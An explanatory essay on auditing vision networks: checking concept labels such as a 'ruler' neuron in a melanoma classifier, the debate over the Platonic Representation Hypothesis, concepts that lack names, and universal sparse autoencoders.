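In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma network already on the market by digitally adding six types of scale bar to photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9 per cent of the harmless moles. Four of the six types reduced this to between 0 and 43.9 per cent, so at least one type made the network classify every harmless mole as melanoma. The share of melanomas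 it recognised didn't change significantly. A researcher who had tried only one of the other two types might have concluded that scale bars did not cause errors.

Editing an image can change more than intended, for example by adding a sharp edge around a pasted object. Photographing the same lesion with and without a ruler avoids this but takes more work.

A different error is to claim that the network relies on a component when it doesn't. Removing the component, usually by setting its activation to zero, catches this error but can't test whether the label is correct. For example, if a component responds to webs and supports the class "garden spider", removing it will lower the class score whether its label is "web" or "spider". Removal can also make an important component look unimportant if other components carry the same information.

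The concept-erasure test used by Canizales and colleagues depends on the reference model, because CLIP's text encoder supplies the direction to erase. If that direction is wrong, the test removes something other than the intended concept.

### Checking the claim "this component detects rulers"

In the melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues audited, WhyLesionCLIP labeled neuron 403 "measurement scale bar". An auditor could start checking this label with CSP, setting γ to 0.5 because skin photographs are so similar. If the contrasting images show similar lesions without rulers and the label stays the same, the label becomes more credible. If the contrasting images also contain rulers, a ruler alone is evidently not enough to activate the neuron.

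Next, the auditor should check whether WhyLesionCLIP can recognise a ruler. Its training text consisted of medically relevant findings, so it probably rarely mentioned rulers. The auditor could test whether the word "ruler" scores higher on 50 photographs with a ruler than on 50 without.

DermLIP and a general CLIP model could then label the same neuron. *Derm1M*, the paper that introduced DermLIP, reports that the model's training text came from educational resources and that its tests included recognising artefacts. The three models therefore learned from quite different text, which makes agreement between them more informative. They might still all choose "ruler" for a neuron that responds to any row of short parallel lines, because such lines in skin photographs usually belong to a ruler.

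Reading the crops would confirm that they contain rulers, but it would leave the same doubt about the lines. Edited images could settle it. Suppose the auditor pastes different things onto clean photographs and records these average activations:

| Added to the photograph | Activation of neuron 403 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| Ruler | 4.1 |
| Blank strip of the same size and colour | 0.5 |
| Parallel lines without a strip | 3.9 |

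In this invented case, the neuron detects parallel lines, so the label "ruler" is too narrow. If the lines alone had given 0.6, the label would have passed a test that none of the reference models could influence.

To test whether the classifier relies on the neuron, the auditor would set the neuron to zero and paste in the rulers again. If a ruler raises the melanoma score by 2.0 with the neuron and by 1.9 without it, the neuron accounts for only 5 per cent of the effect. The real classifier may be similar, since pruning all 40 neurons with spurious labels made it only slightly less sensitive to artefacts.

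## Do different networks share enough concepts for one vocabulary?

CLIP learned from web captions, while most of the networks it helps to explain learned from class labels for a single task. Labelling their components with CLIP assumes that CLIP's space can represent what those networks have learned. Text-to-Concept depends on this assumption more than SemanticLens does, because it needs a simple map between a network's whole feature space and CLIP's. SemanticLens uses CLIP to embed the images directly, but CLIP must still represent what the images that activate a component have in common.

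The accuracy that vision models retain when they use one another's translated features suggests that their concepts overlap a good deal. If this overlap has a general cause, researchers can expect the approach to work for new networks too.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason why different networks might share concepts. They hypothesized that networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and events in the world are the objects.

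The hypothesis concerns which inputs a network treats as similar, not the individual entries of its vectors. To test it, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours. For input i, let N_A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in network A's space and N_B(i) its k nearest neighbours in network B's. Over n inputs, the score is

(1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

When A is a vision model and B is a language model, A receives a photograph and B receives its caption for each input. If the ten nearest photographs and the ten nearest captions have two pairs in common, that input scores 0.2.

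Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark represented images more similarly to one another. Better language models, though trained only on text, also represented Wikipedia captions more like the way vision models represented the matching images.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer to choose from. But *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network that can converge perfectly, and finds that most of its lowest-error solutions do not show this convergence, so good performance alone is not enough to make two networks alike.

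Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption. Certain contrastive training methods, which pull matching pairs together as CLIP's does, reach their lowest loss when the similarity of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together in time. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their images get a similarity of log 4, and so do their captions. The proof fails when captions leave something out. If "a scarf" describes both a red scarf and a blue one, a model trained on the captions can't learn to tell the two apart.

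The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, where identical neighbours would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also expect convergence only from models trained for many tasks, since a special-purpose network may find a shortcut that no other network uses. Many networks that people want to audit, such as skin-lesion classifiers, are special-purpose. In Huh and colleagues' data, CLIP models agreed less with language models after further training on ImageNet classification.

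### Tests and criticisms

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks share nothing. One is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the main directions of variation in two spaces. For unrelated data, its expected value grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers adds a second bias, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

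To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and found the level τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected version of a score s is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

When τ is 0.35, the correction reduces a seemingly moderate similarity of s = 0.40 to 0.08. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it cut the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between shared nearest neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

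Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. Both earlier studies used 1,024 images, a collection so small that a photograph's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it. In a larger collection, a photograph of a car might be matched by a vision model to a car in the same pose, and its caption by a language model to a caption about the same type of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection, which suggests that the two models agree on broad categories.

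*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. But pairs of networks of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, scored much higher on the harder test, between 0.35 and 0.62.

Koepke and colleagues also correlated the models' full lists of distances between ImageNet images. The correlation for vision–language pairs was only 51 to 58 per cent of the correlation for two vision models, and captions longer than about 250 words did not raise it further. When they compared only images of the same class, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so the models seem to share some fine distinctions too.

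They also found that, among newer language models, those that scored better on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, they correlated accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with agreement with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) makes the related point that a raw agreement score mixes agreement about the scene with sensitivity to details of the caption. However, Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their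 result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

With good captions, some separately trained vision and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text encoders. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. So for a reference model like CLIP, we have better evidence that its image embeddings resemble those of other vision models than that its words fit them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

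### Similar spaces can have different components

Two networks can have perfectly matching spaces but different neurons. Suppose network A has one neuron for dogs and one for lorries, so a dog gives the activations (1, 0) and a lorry gives (0, 1). Network B has the same space rotated by 45 degrees, so a dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and a lorry gives (−0.71, 0.71). Distances and angles are the same in both networks, so CKA and the nearest-neighbour score show perfect agreement. But B's second neuron responds equally to dogs and lorries, and B has no neuron that responds to only one of them. Bau and colleagues saw the same effect when they rotated AlexNet's channels.

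*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) measured how well neurons match under favourable conditions, using four networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy. Li and colleagues paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Matches were weakest in the fourth layer. The paper suggests that one network might have six neurons for faces where another has five, which would leave one neuron without a partner. Small groups of neurons often covered the same subspace in both networks, but the individual neurons had different directions within it.

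An overall similarity score can also understate how much two networks share. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which networks that solve hard tasks should share individual axes, but one network may still have more copies of an axis than another. If network B had A's two neurons plus nine more copies of the dog neuron, every neuron would have a counterpart in the other network, but the distances between images would differ and CKA could be low.

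Matching activations don't show what two neurons represent either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve philosophy's long-standing *disjunction problem*. For example, if spiders and webs always appear together, correlations can't show whether a neuron represents spiders, webs or the combined category "spider or web".

### Concepts without names

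Networks may also have concepts for which people have no words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently, so a machine's concepts seldom match human ones exactly.
2. To understand or control a machine, people have to be able to refer to its concepts.
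3. An existing word refers to such a concept inaccurately, and an accurate description is often too long to reuse.
4. New words would be short, and people could combine them with the rest of language.

They conclude that understanding AI requires new words.

Hewitt and colleagues mostly assume the first premise, though they give examples such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert Go players. The third premise applies directly to labels from CLIP. Once people call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they may stop looking for ways it differs from what they mean by sentiment. A method that can choose only from existing words risks this mistake with every component it labels.

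One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between their concepts and ours. Another objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. They accept this may be true but say nobody would want to replace the word "house" with its definition every time.

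This concession weakens their conclusion, since a long description is inconvenient but can still convey the concept. A shared semantic space also makes new words easy to create. The average of a component's crops is already a vector, so researchers can give it an invented name and search other networks for it. They would still have to learn from the crops what the name means.

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a concept this way. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in its network for concepts behind its plans. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it rejected. A concept was the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfied

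v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations for the chosen and the rejected line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They tested whether an earlier version of the network could learn each concept from example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To select for novelty, they kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept's vector better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

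Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. These are the shares of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test.

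The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakens the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but understood the point after seeing the solution. Provoking pawn weaknesses is a familiar idea in chess, and Schut and colleagues linked the concept behind the puzzle to known ones such as gaining space. The concept has no name, but a few sentences can explain much of it.

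### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Some concepts might be impossible to explain at any length. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a concept *alien* if it matters to a network's computation but people fundamentally cannot understand it. If most of a network's important concepts were alien, interpretability research could not succeed.

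Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds, in its strong form, that people can understand everything that matters to how an intelligence behaves, provided that the intelligence's implicit knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The complexity class is meant to restrict the claim to intelligences that people can in principle explain, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work. They argue that the field needs at least the weak form, but they don't argue that the principle is true.

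The chess study fits the principle but can't show how often it holds. The filter removed concepts that another network could not learn, so the grandmasters saw only those that were likely to be teachable.

Labelling with a reference model requires more than this principle. The reference model must also represent the concept and be able to match it with a phrase, and it may well fail to do so for some concepts that people understand.

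### Missing words and missing concepts

Suppose a component responds to converging perspective lines, and its three crops show a corridor, a railway and an avenue of trees. In an invented reference space, the first three dimensions stand for these scenes and the fourth for converging lines. If the reference model registers the lines, the crops are at (1, 0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2). If it doesn't, the last entry is 0 in all three. The phrases for the scenes lie along the first three dimensions. These are the results with SemanticLens's averaging:

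| The reference model | Best phrase | Similarity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the concept and a phrase for it | "converging lines" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| has the concept but no phrase for it | "corridor", "railway" and "avenue" tie | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| lacks the concept | "corridor", "railway" and "avenue" tie | 0.58 | 0 |

Similarity is lowest when the reference model represents the lines but has no phrase for them. If it doesn't represent them at all, the same wrong labels score much higher.

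Labels such as "dog" usually belong in the first row. Skin diagnoses belong in the second row for general CLIP models, because linear classifiers could identify them from the image embeddings far better than comparisons with phrases could. The snail shells described earlier would belong in the third row if the image encoder gave left-coiling and right-coiling shells the same embedding.

A low score against every phrase shows only that no phrase on the list is close to the component's embedding. The right phrase may be missing from the list, as it was for the unlabelled neurons in the "Ox" audit. The scores could also be low because the component is polysemantic or its crops contain too much background. A high score doesn't prove that the reference model has the concept either, since the snail shells would still score highly for "shell".

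Clarity separates the last two rows of the table, but it would not help with the snail shells, whose crops look alike whichever way they coil. A better test is to train a linear classifier on the reference model's embeddings to separate images that activate the component from similar images that do not, then test it on new images. If the classifier fails despite plenty of training images, the reference model probably lacks the concept, at least in a form that a linear method can use. If it succeeds, the embeddings contain either the concept or something that correlates with it. If it succeeds but a range of suitable phrases still scores low, the words are probably the problem.

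### Shared spaces without a reference model

Researchers can also build a common space from the networks they are studying. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) presents ConceptEvo, a method for comparing networks at different stages of training. ConceptEvo samples pairs of neurons that activate strongly together in a base network at one stage, and places neurons that are often paired near each other. It then projects the neurons of other networks and stages into the same space.

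Researchers can use this space to follow how a group of neurons changes during training and to look for abnormal patterns. But neurons that activate together don't necessarily have similar meanings, so a neuron for spiders could end up beside a neuron for webs. The base network also takes the place of the reference model, and a concept it lacks may have no suitable place in the space.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid choosing a base network. They trained a single set of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels. Each network i has its own encoder and decoder, but the latents z are common to all. If h_i is network i's list of activations for a patch of an image, then

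z = TopK(W_i (h_i − b_i))

ĥ_j = D_j z

Here W_i and b_i belong to network i's encoder, D_j is network j's decoder, and TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, so training favours latents that are useful for several networks.

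How far the networks share a latent depends on how often it is active on the same patches. If a latent is active on 100 patches in each network, but only 30 of those patches are the same in all three, it is equally common in every network but the overlap is only 30 per cent. In the experiment, over 1,000 latents were about equally common in all three networks. The average overlap was 27 per cent for DINOv2, 33 per cent for the ImageNet transformer and 34 per cent for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, it was between 50 and 80 per cent.

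These figures may overstate how much the networks have in common, because training selects for shared latents. Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network. Depending on the network, only 23 to 38 per cent of the universal latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in that network's own autoencoder.

Some latents were active only for DINOv2, including ones that responded to converging perspective lines, sloping backgrounds and tilted views. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captions, so a reference model trained on captions may lack some of DINOv2's concepts. The evidence is not conclusive, because SigLIP might represent perspective in a way the autoencoder did not capture.

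A space of this kind can include concepts that have no name, and it doesn't depend on a list of words. But researchers can't search it with a phrase, and a person has to look at the images for each latent to learn what it means. Adding another network also requires more training, and training on the first three took about three days on one graphics processor. CLIP, by contrast, can embed a new network's components without training.

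Researchers can combine the two approaches by finding latents with a universal sparse autoencoder and labelling their top images with CLIP. If CLIP has no good phrase for a latent, a person can still name it by studying its top images.
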